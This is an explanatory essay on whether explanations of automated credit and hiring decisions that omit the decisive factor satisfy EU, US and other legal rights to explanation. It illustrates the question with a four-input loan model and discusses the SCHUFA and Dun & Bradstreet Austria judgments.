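# Whether explanations that leave out the decisive factor can satisfy a legal right to explanation

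## What is being explained, and to whom?

A right to explanation entitles a person to learn why an automated system refused them a loan, a job or an account. European Union law and United States credit law both contain versions of it. Usually the company or authority that made the decision also writes the explanation, and the person who receives it cannot inspect the system. Such an explanation can contain only true statements and still leave out the factor that decided the case.

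### How an automated decision comes about

A bank deciding whether to lend wants to know if the applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It does know things such as her salary, her age and how much of her credit limit she uses. Each piece of information used in the calculation is an input (computer scientists say "feature"). A model, which is a formula that a computer usually derives from the records of past borrowers, turns the inputs on file into an estimated probability of repayment. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe a rule that approves the loan if this probability is above a threshold τ and refuses it otherwise.

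The bank chooses the threshold. Raising it turns away more people who would have repaid but lets in fewer who default. Freiesleben and colleagues regard the choice as an ethical one because any setting produces some wrong decisions. So a refusal depends both on an estimate about the applicant and on how much risk the bank will accept, and the applicant sees neither. She may not even know all the inputs, since the bank takes some from its own databases or from public records, which can contain mistakes.

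*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four roles in such a case: the creator of the system, the person it judges, the provider of the explanation and its recipient. With an ordinary loan, these reduce to two. The bank is the decision-maker, which uses the model, owes the explanation and chooses how to produce it, and the applicant is the recipient. There are exceptions, since an outside examiner may receive the explanation on the applicant's behalf, but the decision-maker can still run the model as often as it likes, while the recipient gets only a letter. The content of that letter often comes from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision rather than reading it off the model itself.

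### What the explanation is for

The usual starting point is *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. Another purpose is to reveal discrimination. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the US statute that requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal is itself an anti-discrimination law.

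Understanding has practical value, even though it sounds like the least demanding of these. The drafters of the US statute expected rejected applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Understanding can also help people know when not to challenge a decision. One participant quoted in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, wanted citizens to be able to recognise an acceptable decision, so that they would not file complaints merely to delay an inconvenient one.

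People contest decisions that have already been made. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove the error. Lawyers seem to care about this use in particular. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several explanations of a decision on a credit application and asked how well they fitted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The experts' answers depended closely on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights. The study was small, with nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, but it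 is hard to see what else a lawyer would judge an explanation by.

Researchers use the term recourse for advice on what to change to get a better decision in future. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, someone seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and wants to become an applicant who would be approved, while someone contesting the refusal thinks the decision-maker misjudged her.

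On discrimination, Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a lawsuit. Behm had bipolar disorder, and the hiring algorithm took account of personality tests. He could hardly have begun a case without knowing that he would have been offered an interview if he had not scored badly on those tests. To win, he would also have had to show that his illness caused the bad score and had no bearing on the work.

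These purposes call for different facts. Recourse depends on facts a person can change, while a discrimination complaint typically depends on facts she cannot change, like race, sex or age. Huang and Grote conclude that the two sets of facts tend not to overlap, so no single statement of the form "you would have been approved if..." can be expected to serve both purposes. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice about whatever is easiest to change might conceal that a decision largely depended on race, and might persuade people that they controlled the outcome when they did not.

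The point also holds outside lending. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who is wondering whether to replace his thatched roof and hears about a house fire that had more than one cause, including thatch. An explanation that cites the thatch may be as informative as one that cites another cause, but only the first helps him decide about his roof.

*Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that recourse has ethical downsides and that explanations should aim at understanding instead, so a lender who only gives sound advice has not done enough. Huang and Grote think even understanding is too little. Suppose race was not the main reason an applicant was refused, but she would have been accepted had she been of another race, with everything else the same. On their view she should be able to contest the decision on that ground, which she could not learn from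 an explanation limited to the main reason. This seems right if the explanation is meant partly to help her contest the decision, but it is much less obvious if the only aim is to help her get the next loan.

### Why the two parties may want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When an engineer debugs her own company's model, she and her colleagues all want the most revealing explanation available. But a bank that has refused a loan can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to supply one that gives her no grounds to do so. Huang and Grote add that the discovery of an error may damage trust in the company or expose it to liability.

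*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists other motives for choosing a particular explanation, including profit. A rejected job applicant might be told that knowing the programming language Python would have earned him an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. The explanation could be true, but the company would have chosen it over other true explanations because it helps sell courses.

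Decision-makers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets, other people's privacy and the risk that applicants will game a system they understand. Full disclosure of a model with hundreds of inputs would also overwhelm most readers. Barocas and colleagues argue that any explanation short enough to be useful must leave things out, and that whoever chooses what to include gains power over the recipient, which they can use well or badly. An omission therefore doesn't prove bad faith. The two sides' interests also overlap to some extent, since a bank gains a customer when a refused applicant improves her finances and returns.

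This argument rests mostly on incentives, and Goethals and colleagues describe scenarios rather than actual incidents. But a legal right that worked only when the decision-maker was well-meaning would not be worth much, so it is reasonable to plan for those incentives.

### False explanations, simplified ones and omissions

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a fictional story in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Bob decides on loans with a model that uses income, gender and years worked. He refuses Alice a loan, and when she asks why, he truthfully tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Bob never told her that she would also have been accepted at the outset if she had identified as male,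 even though he had stated a preference for explanations that change as few inputs as possible, which would have favoured the one about gender.

Bob's explanation was not false. A false explanation would make an untrue claim about the model, for example that Alice's age counted against her when the model does not use age. Under the conditions in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with intent to deceive, in a setting where he vouches for its truth. A false explanation from Bob would therefore be a lie if he knew it was false and meant to deceive Alice. Anyone with access to the model could show that it was false.

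It was not merely simplified either, because a simplified explanation drops detail, such as the exact weight of each input, but keeps whatever would have reversed the decision. The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on how machines can explain their plans, allows that even a minimal explanation might count as a lie by omission if it is short only because it relies on the listener's false beliefs.

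The literature on deception has several names for what Bob did. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2019) studies deception by hiding information instead of supplying false information. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) uses "paltering" for the active use of true statements to create a mistaken impression, and distinguishes it from passively failing to mention something. Bob arguably did both. *AVCORP* (2026) uses "strategic omission" for a true account arranged so that the missing facts lead to a false conclusion.

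A simpler definition that ignores the speaker's motives works better for the legal question. An input is a **decisive factor** if changing it alone would have reversed the decision. An **omission** occurs when every statement in an explanation is true but a decisive factor is missing, whether or not anyone intended to leave it out. Goethals and colleagues note that some explanation software has its operator specify which inputs may appear in the results. If the operator excludes demographic inputs, the explanations will never mention them, however the model uses them. The operator may have excluded them simply because applicants cannot change them.

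Philosophers have not settled the separate question of whether an omission amounts to deception. The survey of definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) covers whether deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief, or whether keeping them from a true one is enough.

### A loan model with four inputs

A very small model makes all this easier to check. Suppose a lender computes

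Score = 100 − 20L − 15H − 15B − 30P

and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Each letter is 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it does not: L for a low income, H for a short credit history, B for high card balances and P for an address in a postcode on the lender's list. The applicant has a good income, but the other three descriptions fit her, so L = 0 and H = B = P = 1. She scores 100 − 15 − 15 − 30 = 40, and the lender refuses her.

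| What changes | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Refused |
| Credit history only (H = 0) | 55 | Refused |
| Card balances only (B = 0) | 55 | Refused |
| Postcode only (P = 0) | 70 | Approved |
| Credit history and card balances together | 70 | Approved |

The postcode is the only decisive factor. Someone with exactly her finances but an address outside the listed postcodes would have received the loan. A longer credit history or lower card balances would not have changed the decision.

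A lender would be quick to point to the last row of the table. Credit history and card balances together took 30 points off her score, as many as the postcode did, and she would be approved if she put both right. So the postcode is not *the* reason for her refusal in any deep sense. Bordt and colleagues even deny that complicated models generally have a single true reason for a decision. The definition of a decisive factor is compatible with their view, because it depends only on what anyone with the formula can confirm by changing one input and adding up the points again. It can also pick out no input, or more than one. An applicant with all four marks against her scores 20, and no single change would get her approved. If she had only a low income and a listed postcode, she would score 50, and changing either would be enough.

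The formula also sets a stricter standard in the listed postcodes, which no applicant could guess from her own refusal. Any one of low income, a short credit history or high card balances is enough for the lender to refuse people there, while it refuses people elsewhere only if they have all three.

We can't tell from the arithmetic why the lender keeps such a list. Borrowers in those postcodes may default more often, or the postcode may be a proxy, an input that stands in for another because the two are correlated, or both. Huang and Grote mention that American ZIP codes can stand in for race in highly segregated areas. Freiesleben and colleagues use a refusal based on a neighbourhood's high default rate as their example of something an applicant might contest, but she can contest it only if she knows that this was the reason.

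Suppose the lender writes to her that her short credit history and high card balances lowered her score. This is true, and the lender could truthfully add that she would be approved if she fixed both. She would have sensible advice but would not know that her address affected the decision. May the lender lawfully leave her address out of the explanation?

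## What do the laws require an explanation to contain?

The answer depends first on where the applicant sought credit. A lender in Ohio has 30 days to give her the main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she may ask for them. A lender in Vienna can leave most of the explaining until she asks, but must then tell her something about how its system reached the result. No law discussed here uses the idea of a decisive factor, so a lot depends on the meaning of vaguer words such as "meaningful", "principal" and "main".

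### EU data protection law

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), has applied since May 2018 to automated decisions of all kinds, not only those about credit. It places duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In the loan example, the controller is the lender.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR each entitle a loan applicant to know whether the lender uses automated decision-making and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks for access to the data it holds.

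The three articles differ in timing. Under Article 13, the lender must supply the information when it collects the data, before it decides anything. Under Article 14, it normally has up to a month. An applicant can make a request under Article 15 at any time, including after a refusal, and the lender then has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Article 15 is therefore the useful one for a rejected applicant, if she knows about it. Custers and Heijne (2022) call this right of access essential for exercising the other GDPR rights.

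The duty to describe the logic is guaranteed for decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on either exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. If a loan officer really weighs an automated score against other evidence before refusing an applicant, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and then the duty to describe the logic is much less certain.

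Recital 71 lists the same safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

The GDPR contains little on how accurate or complete an explanation must be. Article 12 requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and in plain language. These requirements are mostly about presentation, and "concise" gives a lender some reason to leave things out. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, but a controller may not refuse all information on that ground.

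### The dispute of 2017

In 2017 several legal scholars argued that the GDPR required an explanation only of how an automated system works in general, not of why it decided a particular case as it did. This contradicted the many commentators who, before the GDPR took effect, said it would create a right to an explanation of every automated decision.

They made three main arguments. First, only a recital mentions explaining a particular decision, and the legislators had considered putting similar words in an article but dropped them. Second, Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is a decision to explain, so "the logic involved" can refer there only to the system, and Article 15 uses the same words and presumably means the same thing. Third, the duty applies mainly to decisions made solely by automated means, so a company can avoid it by adding a human to the process.

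Other scholars replied that the name of the right mattered less than what Articles 13 to 15 required. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. She can do little to contest a decision if she knows only that the lender uses a scoring system. They also pointed out that a person can invoke Article 15 after the decision, when there is something specific to explain.

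The second group seems to have had the stronger argument, partly because a general description of a model like the one in the loan example can, if detailed enough, also explain an individual decision. If the lender gave the applicant its formula and the data it held on her, she could calculate her own score of 40 and see that another postcode would have raised it to 70. She could not do this if the lender told her only that it considers income, credit history, card balances and place of residence. Much of the dispute was therefore about how detailed information must be to count as "meaningful". In *Case C‑203/22* (2025), which concerned a request under Article 15, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that the right exists.

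The text of the law may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 and letting controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. The second change might make it harder for a loan applicant to collect evidence for a complaint, depending on how the final version defines those purposes. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on the parts of the Commission's package outside the AI Act in the first half of 2027.

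### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) sets a more specific rule for consumer loans and has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages. As a directive, it binds lenders through the national laws that implement it, and their wording can differ slightly between countries.

Article 18(8) applies where the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This is a much lower threshold than "solely" in the GDPR, and the article still applies when a loan officer takes part. The consumer may then request human intervention, which includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness". The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer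 may also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

The lender must explain the assessment, which in the example is the score of 40. Because the paragraph also refers to effects on the decision, the lender must disclose the threshold too. The applicant can't tell how a score of 40 affected her application unless she knows that the lender required 60. Many lenders wouldn't volunteer that much. But the paragraph doesn't require the lender to list its reasons, and "clear and comprehensible" describes only how easy the explanation is to follow. A letter about credit history and card balances could meet that standard even if it left out the decisive factor.

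The lender must tell a rejected consumer without delay that it has refused the credit and, where relevant, that it used automated processing, but the consumer must still ask for an explanation. Under a separate rule in Article 19, if the refusal is based on a search of a credit database, the lender must identify the database and the categories of data it took into account. This would help a consumer whose problem is a mistake in the database.

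### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". Its current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Article 86 places the duty on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system, which in the example is again the lender.

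The right arises when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for a few critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. Its entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose bank closes her account after a fraud alert may have no claim under this article.

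Anyone who qualifies can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of both the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender that described only how its software fitted into the approval process would still have to explain the main elements of its decision. The Act does not define "main elements", though Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

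Article 86 covers decisions in which a human takes part, as long as the deployer relied on the system's output. But its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a borrower who can use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive may gain little from it. Job applicants stand to gain more. Article 99 lists provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 86 is not among them, so the penalty depends on each member state's general rules.

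Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but it is hard to say whether anyone can use it yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. The exceptions in Article 113 cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments left unchanged every application date they did not specifically address.

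A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, because the rule that gives these systems that status, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part. This argument is not very strong, since Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list is already public. The legislators' reasons for the delay also have little to do with explanations. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and a lender needs none of these to tell someone why it refused her a loan.

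The better reply relies on the amended Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date of 2 December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to operators, including deployers, only if they significantly change the systems' design from that date on. The only exception is the list of prohibited practices in Article 5, which applies regardless. Read literally, the paragraph covers every credit-scoring system now in use. The right to explanation in Article 86 would therefore bind none of their deployers before 2 December 2027, and after that only those whose systems had been significantly redesigned. Recital 39 extends the exemption to further units of the same type and model. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private lenders have none.

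A court could reject this reading and limit Article 111(2) to the requirements for designing and selling systems, which Recital 39 mostly discusses. Until then, it is safest to treat Article 86 as formally in force but without practical effect for most people until the December 2027 rules apply.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

US federal law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it does have a rule for credit decisions, whether made by a computer or a bank manager. Congress added the rule in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), an anti-discrimination statute from 1974. A lender must give reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, closing an account or making its terms worse. The lender gives these reasons in a document called an adverse action notice.

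Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes as *12 CFR Part 1002*, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender can either include its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to request them. If she requests them, the lender must supply them within 30 days. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The lender cannot just cite internal policy or tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score, so "your score was 40 and you needed 60" would be insufficient.

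The CFPB's official commentary explains how to apply this, and lenders take it seriously because the statute protects them from liability when they rely on it in good faith. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For a credit scoring system, it adds that "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". None of the other laws discussed here comes as close to requiring a complete explanation, but this requirement covers only principal reasons, and neither the regulation nor the commentary defines "principal".

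Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, which gives lenders an obvious place to stop. Lenders also need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They can give "length of residence" as a reason even if they refused an applicant because she had not lived at her address long enough. For the applicant in the example, the word "postcode" alone might be sufficient. But a lender can't leave out a real reason just because it would look odd. Under the commentary, a lender has to disclose the age of an applicant's car if it was an actual reason for the refusal, even when she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

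Some rules depend on how the lender has built its system. If it automatically rejects applicants for a factor such as bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor. A lender that rejected everyone from the listed postcodes would therefore have to mention the postcode. The lender in the example instead deducts 30 points for those postcodes, so it must work out which of several deductions were the principal reasons for a refusal. If a lender combines a score with a human review, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score was inconclusive and the reviewer then refused her.

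### Two ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for this, and also accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the factors on which she falls furthest below it become the reasons. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

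Suppose that 80% of the lender's applicants live in the listed postcodes, 30% have a short credit history and 40% have high card balances. The average applicant then loses 24 points for postcode (80% of 30), 4.5 for credit history and 6 for card balances. The people who barely passed are those who scored 65, the lowest passing score possible in this model. They have a low income and either a short credit history or high card balances; suppose they divide evenly between the two. None of them lives in a listed postcode, because an applicant who does scores 70 if she loses no other points and fails if she loses any.

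| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those scoring 65 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −30 | −24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Credit history | −15 | −4.5 | 10.5 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Card balances | −15 | −6 | 9 | −7.5 | 7.5 |

Her postcode is by far the main reason for the refusal when she is compared with applicants who barely passed, but it ranks third, after credit history and card balances, when she is compared with everyone who applied. The model and the applicant are the same in both columns. The postcode ranks lower in the second comparison because most applicants get the same deduction, so it hardly distinguishes her from them, even though that deduction is why she was refused the loan.

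As well as choosing the group, the lender can choose how to read "slightly above". If it included scores of 70, people with a listed postcode and no other problem would join the comparison group, and the gap of 30 would shrink. If they made up most of the group, even this method could rank the postcode last.

If only three factors count against an applicant, a careful lender can list them all and still give fewer than four reasons. But a model with several hundred inputs has far more candidate reasons than places on the list, so the ranking determines what the applicant learns. The commentary accepts two ranking methods that can disagree, yet it also forbids the lender to omit a principal reason. It was presumably written with simple scorecards in mind, on which the two methods would usually give similar answers. They may well agree in most cases, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

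Listing the key factors behind an applicant's credit score does not satisfy a lender's ECOA duty, according to the CFPB's commentary, because those factors explain the score and not necessarily the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose a credit score it used and up to four of those factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

### The withdrawn circulars

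In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complicated models. The first, Circular 2022-03, stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender using them must still be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

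The sample forms attached to Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest box when the real reason was different or more specific. For example, if a model rejected people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

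The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders' legal duties did not change, because the circulars only interpreted existing law. The statute still requires specific reasons, and the commentary on accuracy and excluded factors remains. Appendix C of Regulation B also still warns that a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" if it actually used another. But lenders no longer have an official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, or any official guidance aimed at post-hoc methods. A lender therefore has more room to argue either point than it had in 2024.

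### Some other regimes

Several US states have tried to require explanations for decisions outside credit. Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, borrowed ECOA's language and called for a statement of the "principal reason or reasons" for adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. It also called for an account of how, and how much, the AI system had contributed to the decision. The state has since passed SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

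California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions. Businesses already doing so must comply by 1 January 2027. If a consumer asks, the business must explain the technology's logic in plain language, so that she can understand how the technology processed her data to produce an output about her. The business must also tell her how it used that output. It may withhold trade secrets. The rules cover lending in principle, but the underlying statute exempts data that fall under federal financial privacy law, so the rules will probably help rejected job applicants more than rejected borrowers.

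The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow controllers to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards. These include giving people "information about" the decisions taken about them and letting them contest those decisions. The new articles do not specify that the information must include reasons, although Article 15 of the UK GDPR still entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

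Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds the principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, but only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. That qualification favours decision-makers with complicated models and is the opposite of the CFPB's 2022 position.

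The table sets the main texts side by side, leaving out Colorado.

| Legal text | Trigger | Required content | Words on accuracy or completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Collection of data, or a request for access; guaranteed for decisions under Article 22 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", significance and consequences | Concise, transparent and intelligible; nothing on completeness |
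| GDPR, Article 22 and Recital 71 | Solely automated decision with legal or similar effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest; explanation only in the recital | None for the explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer's request, where the credit assessment involves automated processing | Explanation of the assessment, including logic, risks and effects on the decision | "Clear and comprehensible" |
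| AI Act, Article 86 | Request after a significant decision based on an Annex III system | Role of the system and "main elements" of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Any adverse action on credit, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | Must accurately describe the factors used; no principal reason left out |
| California privacy rules | Consumer's request about a significant automated decision | Logic of the technology and how the business used its output | Must let her understand how it produced the output; trade secrets exempt |
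| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22C | Request for access; significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the logic and the decision | "Meaningful", for the logic only |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI result that affects a person | Main criteria and principles behind the result | Clear and meaningful, as far as technically and reasonably possible |

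## How have courts and regulators applied these rights?

European courts have mainly applied the GDPR, especially its phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", because the other EU rules are so new. Most of the cases below concern credit scores. The judgments set out what a company must reveal once someone takes it to court, and the facts of the cases show how much companies had revealed before then.

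### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau whose scores estimate how likely someone is to pay. Banks, phone companies and landlords use these scores. For a long time, a person with a bad score had nobody to ask about it. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a commentary on the German courts' treatment of SCHUFA, the bank referred people to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

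One woman challenged this after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her her score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but it withheld the individual items and their weights as a trade secret. She complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who declined to act. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the commissioner thought SCHUFA had answered her questions adequately and as the law required. She went to court, and the Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score was an automated decision.

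In December 2023, the CJEU held in Case C-634/21 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it generates a score automatically and another business, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank usually could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The ruling places the duty to explain on the bureau, which has that information.

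It does not solve the problem completely, because the bureau may not have all the information either. In the loan example, one lender calculates the score and sets the threshold. Suppose instead that a bureau calculates the applicant's score of 40 and sends it to a lender that requires 60. The bureau can tell her that her postcode lowered her score by 30 points, but it may not know that she was only 20 points short. The lender knows the shortfall but not what lowered her score. Neither could tell her that the postcode was a decisive factor without asking the other.

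Bureaus can also dispute whether "draws strongly" applies, since a lender can say that it considered other things as well. Courts are still working through the consequences. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court restated the test in a dispute that began with an emailed request for access to personal data in April 2021 (gesetzefinden.at, 2026).

### A phone contract for €10 a month

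The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C‑203/22, 2025), which confirmed the right to an explanation, gives the most detailed guidance on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

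CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more. It had already told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" when calculating it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand how the bureau had arrived at the score.

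The decision became final, but the bureau sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so, saying that the bureau had already told her enough. As in the SCHUFA case, a public authority accepted an explanation that the recipient could not use. CK went back to court, this time to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

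- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, so that she could see, for example, whether a slightly different age would have counted differently.

The expert also wanted the bureau to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. With equivalent information, the applicant in the loan example would find the decisive factor in a few minutes.

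The information the bureau had sent CK, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the bureau's information did not match the facts, so it asked the CJEU whether the right of access lets a person verify what she receives. It reasoned that the right would be useless if companies could send incorrect information.

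The CJEU was more cautious, partly because it interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts. It allowed that the bureau might not have given CK the profile it prepared for the phone company, in which case her right of access to her own data would entitle her to see it. As part of the logic involved, the bureau would have to explain any difference, "assuming it to be established", between that profile and the one it had described to her.

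The judgment therefore does not establish that the bureau misled CK, but it does mean that a company can't explain one score and apply another. The CJEU did not give CK a general right to everything she would need to check the bureau's answer herself, such as the list of other people's scores.

### What the Court required

To decide what "meaningful" meant, the CJEU compared the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words closer to "useful", the Romanian text uses one closer to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it is valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't choose the least demanding one and send information that is easy to read but useless.

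They also agreed with the scholars who had argued in 2017 that the information must enable someone to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. Because the explanation must cover what was actually applied, a leaflet about how credit scoring generally works would not be enough, and neither would an account of some other calculation.

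The judgment adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as also covering how the company used the data. The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the judgment, since it is hard to explain a procedure without saying what it does with the data.

The CJEU held that a company does not meet these requirements by merely sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. This rules out the formula as a complete answer, though the expert in Vienna had wanted it as part of one. The judges were presumably thinking of customers who would receive several pages of algebra and learn nothing. But the two kinds of disclosure they rejected are the least likely to leave anything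 out, while a short explanation in plain language requires someone at the company to choose what to include.

The judgment does not stop a company from sending a formula together with an explanation of it. The formula in the loan example is one line of subtraction, which few judges would call complex. The CJEU also made clear that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a company with a complicated model has to find a simpler way to describe what the model did.

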